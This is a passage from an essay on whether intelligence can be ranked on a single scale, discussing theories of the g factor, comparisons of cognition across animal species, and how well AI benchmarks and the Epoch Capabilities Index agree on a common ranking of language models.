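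If, as mutualism proposes, abilities start out separate and strengthen each other, their loadings on g should rise as children grow. But Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade and found no clear rise or fall. Mutualism may still explain some of the positive correlations between abilities, particularly those such as vocabulary and reasoning that plausibly strengthen each other.

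Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is a version of sampling that describes the processes in more detail. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control attention and are needed for many kinds of task. No process is needed for every test item, but the executive ones are needed so often that scores on very different tests correlate.

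The theory also treats the executive processes as a bottleneck. To solve a spatial puzzle, a person has to meet both its executive and its spatial demands, and strength in one can't make up for failure in the other. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the executive demands and a 90 per cent chance of meeting the spatial ones has a 45 per cent chance of solving the puzzle. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50 per cent. Conway and colleagues admit that the original theory treated the executive system as a black box, and that researchers don't agree on which executive processes exist or how to measure them.

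These explanations aren't exclusive. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that a general cause, overlapping processes and mutual help may all contribute.

### Why a factor need not be a thing inside anyone

Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish two ways to interpret a factor. If we analyse readings from several cheap thermometers in different places, the factor we find will be temperature, which is real and causes the readings. An economic index, by contrast, summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause their performance. Spearman thought g was like temperature, but on the sampling and mutualism theories it is more like an index.

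For example, cars that accelerate faster probably also tend to have better brakes, quieter cabins and better sound systems, because expensive cars are better in all these ways. A statistician could extract a general factor of car quality from these correlations and use it to rank the cars, even though no part of a car corresponds to that factor.

A factor also exists only where people differ. If everyone had the same abilities, test scores would differ only by luck and there would be no general factor to extract, but people would still reason and remember. So g describes how people vary, and showing how any one person thinks takes further evidence. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* argues that the theory of general intelligence takes an extra step when it interprets a statistic about many people as something inside each of them.

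Of the three claims in "intelligence is one-dimensional", the single-component claim is the most doubtful here. If Thomson or van der Maas is right, it is false of people. Eve would still rank above Finn, because that ranking depends on how strongly abilities correlate, not on why they do.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily and interpersonal. A person may be good at arithmetic and have no talent for composing music. Gardner accepts that IQ tests measure linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence, though imprecisely, and thinks they don't measure the others.

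Savants seem to support him. Freethought Blogs' *On the absurdity of g* cites Alonzo Clemons, who has an IQ of 40 but can sculpt an animal from memory after a brief glimpse. The post suggests that intelligence has hundreds of dials rather than one.

Psychometricians, who study mental tests, reply that a correlation allows exceptions. The post quotes an estimate of fewer than a hundred savants with such memories in the past century. If Gardner's intelligences were independent, tests of them should hardly correlate, but SAT scores in language and mathematics, two of his main examples, correlate at 0.72. Scores on spatial tests also correlate with g. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI*, which compares measures of ability and personality, reports that psychologists still dispute Gardner's theory because little evidence supports it.

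The positive correlations among verbal, numerical and spatial tests are a strong reply to the claim that the intelligences are independent, but a weaker reply to the claim that the tests leave things out. They can't show whether musical or social skill belongs on the list of intelligences, and some skills that a community values may not correlate positively with the others. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children in Usenge, Kenya, on herbal medicines, which the children used to treat common illnesses. The children's scores did not correlate with their scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and correlated negatively with their English vocabulary. Families there often valued such practical skills above schooling, so children who learned a lot of one may have had less time for the other.

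If knowing how to treat an illness is part of intelligence, the positive manifold (the pattern of positive correlations among mental abilities) is less complete than it appears on standard tests. The psychometric model can accommodate a new ability that correlates positively with the old ones, but if the correlation were negative, we couldn't rank some people against each other unless we could settle how much weight to give the new ability.

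### Gould's charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued, among other things, that factor analysis can describe the same scores in several ways, only some of which include g.

Suppose there are two verbal tests and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6, and tests of different kinds at 0.3. Here are two descriptions, each with two unrelated factors:

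| | General factor | Verbal-versus-spatial factor | Verbal factor | Spatial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tests | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Spatial tests | 0.67 | −0.39 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The first two columns describe everyone by a general ability and a leaning towards words or shapes. The last two describe everyone by a verbal ability and a spatial one, with no general factor. To get the correlation between two tests from either description, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. For a verbal and a spatial test, the first description gives 0.67 × 0.67 − 0.39 × 0.39, and the second gives 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.75. Both come to about 0.3, so we can't tell from the data which description is true.

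Gould was right that the mathematics doesn't force us to believe in a general ability. The second description doesn't name one, but it keeps the pattern that the name referred to. Verbal tests still have a loading of 0.20 on the spatial factor, and spatial tests have the same loading on the verbal factor, so people who are good at one kind of test still tend to be good at the other. Each person's total over the four tests, and therefore their rank, is the same in both descriptions.

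Psychometricians also reply that g is too stable to be an accident of the method. Jensen (1992) pointed out that different sets of tests do yield the same g if each set is large and varied, although they need not. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large group of people takes two varied sets of tests, the two general factors correlate highly and rank people in much the same order. g is also related to things outside the tests. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* cites Jensen's finding that the parts of the Wechsler test with higher loadings on g were generally better at predicting school grades.

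This evidence shows that g is a real regularity, but not that it has a single cause. Thomson's bonds would produce the same stability, because two large, varied sets of tests would both sample most of the bonds and rank people by roughly how many they had. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* says that the cause of the correlations is still a mystery. Gould's warning about treating g as a thing still stands, but the rankings can be meaningful anyway, just as a price index is meaningful without being an object.

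### Do abilities come apart among high scorers?

Spearman noticed that test scores correlated less among typical children than among children with special educational needs. He called this the law of diminishing returns. If it holds, high scorers' results should vary more from one test to another, and it should be harder to say which of two high scorers is smarter.

The largest survey of the evidence supports him. In *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, Blum and Holling (2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that the average correlation between tests falls as ability rises. The size of the effect varies widely. Detterman, Thompson and Plomin recount that Detterman and Daniel found in 1989 that parts of the Wechsler tests correlated more than twice as strongly in low-IQ groups as in high-IQ groups. *Diminishing returns as a function of the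 association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by verbal reasoning score and analysed seven other tests. The first component accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2 per cent among the high scorers.

Some studies have found much less. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at seven, nine and ten. The first component was always larger in the low-ability half, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance except among the seven-year-olds, mainly the girls. In Bardach and colleagues' American data, 26 of 34 estimates were in the direction Spearman expected, two were in the opposite direction, and most of the effects were small. In 2025, Breit, Brunner and colleagues, in *The contribution of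 general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, called the evidence inconclusive.

The effect is probably real but modest, though it still changes how many pairs of people we can rank by dominance. If we treat the Irish figures as g's share of each of ten abilities, someone two standard deviations higher on g than another person would be ahead on all ten about 32 per cent of the time using the low scorers' figure, and about 21 per cent using the high scorers'. A possible explanation for the effect, from process overlap theory, is that weak executive processes hold a person back on almost everything, while performance depends more on specific skills once those processes are strong.

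### What an IQ score licenses

If we treat IQ as a perfect measure of g and keep the earlier assumptions, someone with an IQ of 130 is ahead of someone with an IQ of 90 on any given ability about 97 per cent of the time, and on all ten about 72 per cent. The first person would almost certainly score higher on any other broad set of similar tests too. We can reasonably call that person smarter, as long as the tests cover what we mean by the word.

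For scores of 104 and 100, the chance of being ahead on a given ability is only about 57 per cent. A bad night's sleep could reverse the scores, and a different choice of tests or weights could reverse the ranking even if both people performed at their best. IQ gives an order for such a pair, but we have little reason to take that order as the answer to who is smarter. (Whether a gap of 40 points is ten times as large as a gap of 4 is a separate question about what kind of scale IQ has.)

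These rankings are for people, and a general factor found among people can't be assumed to hold for other minds, though researchers have looked for such factors in pigeons, AI models and others. Alexander lists some reasons human abilities go together. Illness, lead poisoning and poor schooling hold back many abilities at once, and people's brains are built on the same plan. None of this applies to a pocket calculator, so we can't infer anything about its vocabulary from its speed at arithmetic.

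## Can animal species be ranked by intelligence?

Human abilities tend to correlate partly because people's brains share a plan, while the brains of a parrot and a horse have much less in common. Kelly, arguing against the idea of superhuman AI, lists eight animals: a gorilla, a cat, a horse, a squirrel, a dolphin, a blue whale, a parrot and an octopus. He says that we should be able to rank them if intelligence had a single dimension, but that we have no scientific evidence of such a ranking. He also claims that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far more than any human could do.

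Even if nobody can rank all eight, some pairs may have a clear order. To find out which, we need tests that are fair to very different animals.

### The ladder of nature

Aristotle ranked living things by degree of perfection, with humans at the top. This *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, persisted after Darwin as a scale running from fish through reptiles and mammals to humans. In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised psychologists for still relying on it. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, thinks they were right. Living species are the tips of branches on an evolutionary tree, and no tip is higher than another. Rats didn't descend from goldfish, so an experiment on both can't show how one kind of mind turned into the other. Dewey (2007) adds that we would have no reason to expect a slightly smarter rat to think like a cat.

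Species descend in a branching tree rather than up a ladder, but we can still rank them by a trait they have now. Elephants are heavier than mice, for example, though they aren't descended from them. Macphail accepts that if one species could solve a wider range of problems than another, we could reasonably call it more intelligent, though we couldn't infer anything about its ancestors from this. The psychologist Gary Greenberg goes further and defends a modified ladder of levels of complexity. Whether species fall into levels of intelligence depends on how they perform.

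### Toddlers and apes on the same tasks

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to get something out of reach. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had just watched, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying to do. Testing took three to five hours per participant.

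The researchers were testing the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes. If so, the children should have led by about as much on physical tasks as on social ones. Instead, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent on the physical tasks, and the orangutans 59. On the social tasks the children averaged 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. These are the percentages for six groups of tasks:

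| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading others' gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

On these averages, children and chimpanzees each dominate orangutans. Children don't dominate chimpanzees, because chimpanzees score a point higher in two rows. But children score higher overall on any weighting that gives the three social rows a combined weight of more than about 6 per cent.

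Chimpanzees and children nearly tied on the physical tasks overall, but they differed widely on some of them. Chimpanzees succeeded on the stick task 74 per cent of the time and children 23 per cent. Children were better at using a noise to tell where a reward was hidden, succeeding 85 per cent of the time to the chimpanzees' 61. Orangutans also did better than children on the stick task, at 38 per cent, though that gap could be luck. When we compare all 16 tasks separately, children no longer dominate orangutans either.

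Herrmann and colleagues warn that the percentages mean little in themselves, because guessing works on some tasks and not on others. They also accept that a different set of tasks could have produced different results, and they expect more disagreement about their choice of social tasks than about their choice of physical ones. The study compares toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, and adult humans would do far better than the toddlers.

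Other animals have since done well on similar tests. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable with the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim for a bird. If species formed a ladder of intelligence, monkeys should have scored below apes, and ravens well below both.

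### Do the same species keep winning?

*Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) pooled published experiments on nonhuman primates. It sorted the experiments into nine types and used a statistical model to estimate whether some genera (groups of closely related species) did better across the types. No genus stood out at particular types of experiment, but the genera differed significantly in overall performance. *Apes are smarter than monkeys*, a 2006 post by the blogger Dienekes, lists the top five as orangutans, chimpanzees, spider monkeys, gorillas and a genus of langurs.

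This is better evidence for a ranking than any single test, though two of the top five are monkeys. It is also harder to interpret than a direct comparison, because laboratories had tested different animals in different ways. *A Modular Mind?* stresses the value of using the same methods on every species. It notes that when Schmitt and colleagues did this with their monkeys, one general ability could not explain the differences between species.

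Records from the wild suggest that general differences do exist. *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) discusses tallies of how often observers have seen different birds and primates invent new behaviour, use tools, deceive each other or learn from each other. Groups that are high on one tally tend to be high on the others.

*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) compared many more species, with 567 animals from 36 species, but on only two tasks. In one, an animal learned that food was always under a particular cup, then watched someone move it to another. Squirrels and gerbils tended to go back to the old cup, according to *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014). In the other task, the animal learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching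 straight for the food and hitting the wall.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of a species' score, but it isn't reliable enough to rank Kelly's eight animals without testing them. Such a ranking would put the blue whale first. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyses the cup task and finds that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and that the link with brain size holds only among them. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* describes birds that match apes despite having much smaller brains. It is also unsettled whether absolute or relative brain size is the better predictor. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a comparison of 39 carnivores in which brain size relative to body size predicted success at solving problems.

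It is also unclear how much we can learn about anything else from these two tasks. Ranking 36 species on reaching round a cylinder compares them on one ability, holding back a movement, which the report on ravens and crows distinguishes from the more demanding ability to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of MacLean's comparison but denies that it gives any insight into how self-control evolved.

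### General ability within a species

Researchers have also looked for a general factor among animals of the same species, as Spearman did among schoolchildren; a recent example is *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks. The average was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

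If Eve and Finn's ten abilities had correlated at only 0.185, her lead of two standard deviations on g would have put her ahead on all ten about 6 per cent of the time, instead of 42 per cent. The true correlation for animals may be higher than 0.185, because short or unreliable tests lower measured correlations. It may also be lower, because hunger or confidence, rather than intelligence, could help an animal do well on every task.

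A strong general factor within each species wouldn't be enough to rank the species against each other. Suppose pigeons that remember well also tend to reason well, and the same is true of mice. Pigeons could still be better than mice at remembering and worse at reasoning.

### Ayumu and the numerals

The best-known case of an animal beating people at a mental task is a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* describes how Inoue and Matsuzawa, at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, taught him from the age of four to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then showed him five scattered numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and covered them with white squares after a fraction of a second. He had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers underneath. A random guess would be right once in 120 tries.

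The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and the shortest time is too brief to look around the screen. Nine university students got worse as the time shrank, while Ayumu did about equally well at all three times and clearly beat them at the two shorter ones. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded in 2007 that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans. In Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa speculated that our ancestors had traded this kind of memory for abilities such as language.

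But Ayumu had practised much more than the students. His scores came from ten sessions of 50 trials, after much earlier training, while each student did a single session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people who practised matched his accuracy of about 79 per cent at 210 milliseconds. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, who scored substantially higher than he did. If people can still do this, they haven't lost an ability that needs explaining.

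These replies involve only four people, but the original claim relied mainly on one chimpanzee, Ayumu, the best of the three young ones. His mother Ai, the best of the adults, scored below the students' average. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins summarises a later review that estimates chimpanzees' working memory at around two items, well below an adult human's, and questions whether the numeral task measures working memory at all.

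The replies show that trained people can reach Ayumu's level, but not who learns the task faster, which is what matters if intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, as Chollet proposes. Testing that would require matching the training, and it is hard to say what would count as a match, because the students had used numerals since childhood and Ayumu had spent years with the touch screen.

If Ayumu had kept his lead, it would have been a real but narrow reversal, like the calculator's lead in arithmetic. Some reversals between species are broader. Herrmann and colleagues mention that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones.

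### Why an animal may fail a test

Differences in practice are easier to correct than differences in senses, bodies and motives. An animal may fail a test because it can't see the problem, can't move in the required way or doesn't want the reward. The American Scholar's *Are You Smarter Than My Cat?* mentions researchers who tested whether elephants could recognise themselves in mirrors made for humans, and others who tested primates' memory for faces by showing them human ones. It adds that tool use may depend on dexterity as much as on intelligence. A horse's failure to pick up a stick is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning.

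Motivation probably affected Herrmann's results too. Apes that approached unfamiliar things more readily did better on the physical tasks, so a cautious ape may have understood more than its score suggested. The children were shyer than the apes, but their shyness didn't affect their scores.

One solution is to compare each animal with its own earlier performance. In serial reversal learning, the experimenter rewards an animal for choosing one of two options until it has learned to, then rewards the other option, and keeps switching. Rats get better at adjusting to the switches. Poor eyesight might slow an animal down throughout, but it wouldn't obviously stop the animal from improving. In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman used this method and concluded that rats improve and goldfish don't, which looked like a real difference in intellect. He later retracted the conclusion about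 goldfish. His results also didn't fit a single ranking, because turtles behaved like rats when choosing between places and like fish when choosing between things they saw.

Macphail took the radical position that, because experiments had failed to demonstrate any difference in intellect between non-human vertebrates, we should assume there is none. He treated special skills as adaptations to a species' way of life, separate from general problem-solving ability, which he thought might consist largely of learning which events go together. He made an exception for humans because he believed that only they had a built-in device for acquiring language.

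If Macphail is right, seven of Kelly's eight animals are tied, and only the octopus, which has no backbone, still has to be ranked. Vertebrates could then all be ranked by intelligence, with humans at the top and every other species tied below them. Kelly rejects this because zoology is full of differences in how animals think, but Macphail could reply that some of these differences, such as a squirrel's memory for acorns, are special skills.

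Macphail's proposal is valuable as a standard of evidence. Anyone who claims that cats are smarter than cows has to rule out explanations based on paws, eyesight and appetite. The proposal is much weaker as a factual claim, because failing to prove a difference doesn't prove equality, especially when the tests are crude. The later findings on primates count against it, though a defender could try to explain some of them by differences in dexterity or boldness.

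### Human and mouse, cat and cow

People are smarter than mice, and we can know this without a perfectly fair test. A mouse has a better sense of smell and may have other advantages that nobody has noticed. But a person can plan a journey, explain a rule, mend a tool and work out why a trap didn't close. To rank the mouse higher, we would have to give nearly all the weight to a few skills such as following scents. Psychologists haven't overlooked rodents either, since the laboratory rat was their favourite subject for decades. Even Macphail, as sceptical as anyone about differences between species, accepted that humans are more intelligent than other animals.

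Nobody has established whether cats or cows are smarter. The American Scholar essayist gave up eating anything smarter than her cat, and she decided that included cows. Her friends said that no cow is smarter than a cat, and she admits that she has only a gut feeling to set against theirs. Researchers haven't given the two species a broad set of tests that suits both, so for now the obstacle to ranking them is mostly a lack of evidence. Better tests might show that one is ahead on almost everything, or that each is better at different things.

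Researchers already have evidence that some other pairs have different strengths. Clark's nutcrackers, which live on stored food, typically do better than other members of the crow family at spatial tasks, according to *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, while the highly social pinyon jays do better at social ones. As with Smith and Jones, more testing might not show which bird is smarter.

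Some pairs on Kelly's list are probably easier to rank than others. Gorillas belong to one of Deaner's highest-scoring genera, and squirrels failed a task on which apes as a group did better than chance, so gorillas probably rank above squirrels despite squirrels' memory for buried acorns. The octopus and the parrot are much harder to compare. Kelly is right that nobody can put all eight in order, but that doesn't mean none of them is smarter than another.

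### How much of the human lead is culture?

People learn to read, count and use maps from other people. Herrmann and colleagues think that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. On their account, children's early talent for learning from others lets them pick up what their group already knows, which improves their other mental skills. The toddlers' results fit this account, since the toddlers were far ahead of the apes at social learning but not yet ahead on most physical problems.

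The researchers note that the results also fit another explanation. Humans may be good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, since the children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about causes. We also can't assume that an adult without culture would still only match a chimpanzee on physical problems, because children's brains mature while they are being taught, and the study can't separate the effects of growth and teaching.

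So culture and language account for part of the human lead, but nobody has measured how much. Learning from others is itself an individual ability, and living among others may help it evolve. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both lived under similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems.

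Whether to count culture depends on what we want to compare. Reading and arithmetic count like any other skill if we are comparing what typical adults can do. If we ask instead what an individual could work out alone, much of the human lead may disappear, though probably not enough to make a mouse equal to a person. Ayumu's achievement also depended on culture, because he could take the test only after people had taught him their numerals.

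## Do AI models line up on a single scale?

AI language models avoid some of the problems that make animals hard to compare. They don't differ in body or appetite, and researchers can give hundreds of them exactly the same questions. Most of these questions come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as answering science exam questions or fixing bugs in a computer program. As with tests of people's abilities, the more similar the rankings are across benchmarks, the less the overall ranking depends on how much weight each benchmark gets.

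### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, checked how similarly 17 benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which compares only the models' order on each benchmark. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for two of different kinds. So a model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in coding too.

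If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order about 77 per cent of the time. For benchmarks of different kinds, the figure is about 75 per cent. That is well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, but the benchmarks still rank about a quarter of pairs in opposite orders.

Factor analysis gives a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. In the human samples from non-Western countries, the average was about 46 per cent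 of the variance.

For Eve and Finn, we assumed that a general factor explained 49 per cent of the variance in each of ten abilities. If we raise this to 75 per cent and keep the other assumptions, dominance becomes much more common.

| Lead on the general factor, in standard deviations | Ahead on all ten, if the factor explains 49 per cent | Ahead on all ten, if it explains 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|
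| 0.5 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 6% | 31% |
| 2 | 42% | 93% |
| 4 | 97% | over 99.9% |

A model two standard deviations ahead of another would usually beat it on all ten benchmarks. With a lead of only half a standard deviation, the weaker model would still win on two or three on average, so the choice of benchmarks could easily decide which model looks smarter.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

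Few models have scores on all the same benchmarks. Developers stop using old benchmarks once most models score near 100 per cent, and they can't easily compare weak models on new benchmarks if those models all score near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by joining about 40 benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch now publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

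The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different papers. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

- C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

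If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 per cent. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100 per cent.

The formula can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose there is an easy benchmark and a hard one, each with a slope of 0.1.

1. An old model scores 50 per cent on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. We can call this level 100.
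2. A newer model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark. The formula puts it 20 points higher, at 120.
3. The same model scores 27 per cent on the hard benchmark, so it is 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 130.
4. The newest model scores 73 per cent on the hard benchmark. That puts it 10 points above the difficulty, at 140.

The newest model is therefore 40 points above the old one. The comparison depends on the model in the middle, which took both benchmarks.

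Real scores never fit together this neatly, and nobody knows the slopes in advance. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, and gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single figure. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the ends of a benchmark say little about how good the model is. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (Whether a gap of ten points means the same everywhere on the scale is a question about units.)

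A benchmark's slope affects how much we can learn from it. Epoch estimates that WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but that ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model needs to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better for separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

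### What the index assumes

The formula gives each model a single capability value, and the expected score on every benchmark rises with it. So a more capable model should do better on every benchmark, and any reversal has to be noise. The index therefore can't show that models lie on a single scale, because it assumes they do. Ho and colleagues call this assumption "over-simplified".

We can still check the assumption by comparing the scores predicted from the index with the models' actual scores, and Epoch finds that they are close. The median correlation between the index and an individual benchmark is 0.90, though this is partly circular because the index includes that benchmark. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so at least one benchmark fits the common order quite poorly.

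Epoch AI's method also avoids having someone decide how important each benchmark is. It estimates the weights from the scores, and a benchmark counts for more if its results rise steeply and reliably with the capability estimated from all the benchmarks. This is reasonable if a benchmark that disagrees with the rest is a bad test. But it may disagree because it tests a different ability, and the method then gives that ability little weight. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

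So the weights have a statistical justification, but they don't measure how much each ability matters to intelligence. If nearly all benchmarks tested coding, an ability that mattered only for coding could dominate the index.

### Why mixing generations raises the correlations

Suppose four models from 2021 take two tests. One scores 20 on both, one scores 30 on both, one scores 20 and 30, and the last scores 30 and 20. Their scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Four models from 2025 follow the same pattern with scores of 70 and 80, so their scores are also uncorrelated. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.96, because every new model beats every old one on both tests.

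A high correlation between two benchmarks across older and newer models can therefore hide completely different rankings of models of the same age. Epoch warns about this effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Another includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

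*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, an April 2026 paper by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, estimates the size of the effect. It uses the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in these scores. Krakauer then calculated how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. When he repeated the analysis with these differences, the first component's share fell to 77 per cent.

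All ten correlations stayed positive after this adjustment, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So a model that scored well for its date on one benchmark usually did so on the others. The passage of time explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but far from all of it.

Some of the correlation between tasks comes from differences in model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 language and reasoning tasks and measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models tended to do better on every task. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

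Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, which includes size and allows scores to follow an S-curve, the two largest factors explained 41 and 36 per cent. But a version with the S-curve and without size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, so the S-curve rather than the adjustment for size seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Claims about the exact number of factors therefore call for caution, because changing the shape of the curve can change the number.

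Models can also resemble each other because they share a common origin. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,272 models on 56 academic subjects and found a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects. But about 98 per cent of these models were variants made by people outside the major developers, mostly by modifying a small set of related models. Even separately built models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Thousands of such models therefore provide less evidence about AI in general than their number suggests, just as testing thousands of cousins would tell us less about people than testing thousands of strangers.

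Whether age and size distort the general factor depends on what we want to compare. A large model from 2025 is clearly smarter than a small one from 2021 partly because it is newer and larger, so controlling for age and size would remove the gap we want to measure. But when we rank two large models from the same month, the correlation across all generations makes the ranking look more reliable than it is.

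### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer also claims that models' abilities rose together until early 2024 and have since begun to diverge. On the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven models released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, and later specialised in different ways.

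This may be right, but the evidence is limited. Each figure comes from only seven models, and the earlier period was about twice as long as the later one. Progress over time can raise the correlations more in a longer period, so the choice of periods could explain some of the fall. Scores also bunch together as models approach 100 per cent on older benchmarks, so small random differences have more influence on which model comes first.

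A more dramatic figure in the paper rests on even weaker evidence, an analysis of four models and four benchmarks, which is too few for any statistical test. Among these models, all released from September 2024 onwards, the first component's share was 64 per cent, and a second component seemed to distinguish models that reason at length from models that mainly recall what they learned in training. In the analyses where Krakauer could run a test, by comparing the results with randomly shuffled data, no second component passed.

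The basic claim that the benchmarks correlate positively is better supported. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. (The paper at one point attributes the 28 pairs to a set of six benchmarks, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs, all of which also correlated positively.) However, the correlation between a coding benchmark and a harder test of general knowledge was very weak, at 0.04.

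Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities by subtracting the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, which he takes as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the first component weighs the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores therefore add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the paper's average of −0.24.

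Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding. This suggests that models, like people, have narrower groups of abilities below the general factor.

### Claudiness

The clearest candidate for a second dimension comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The analysis included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely large enough to distinguish from noise.

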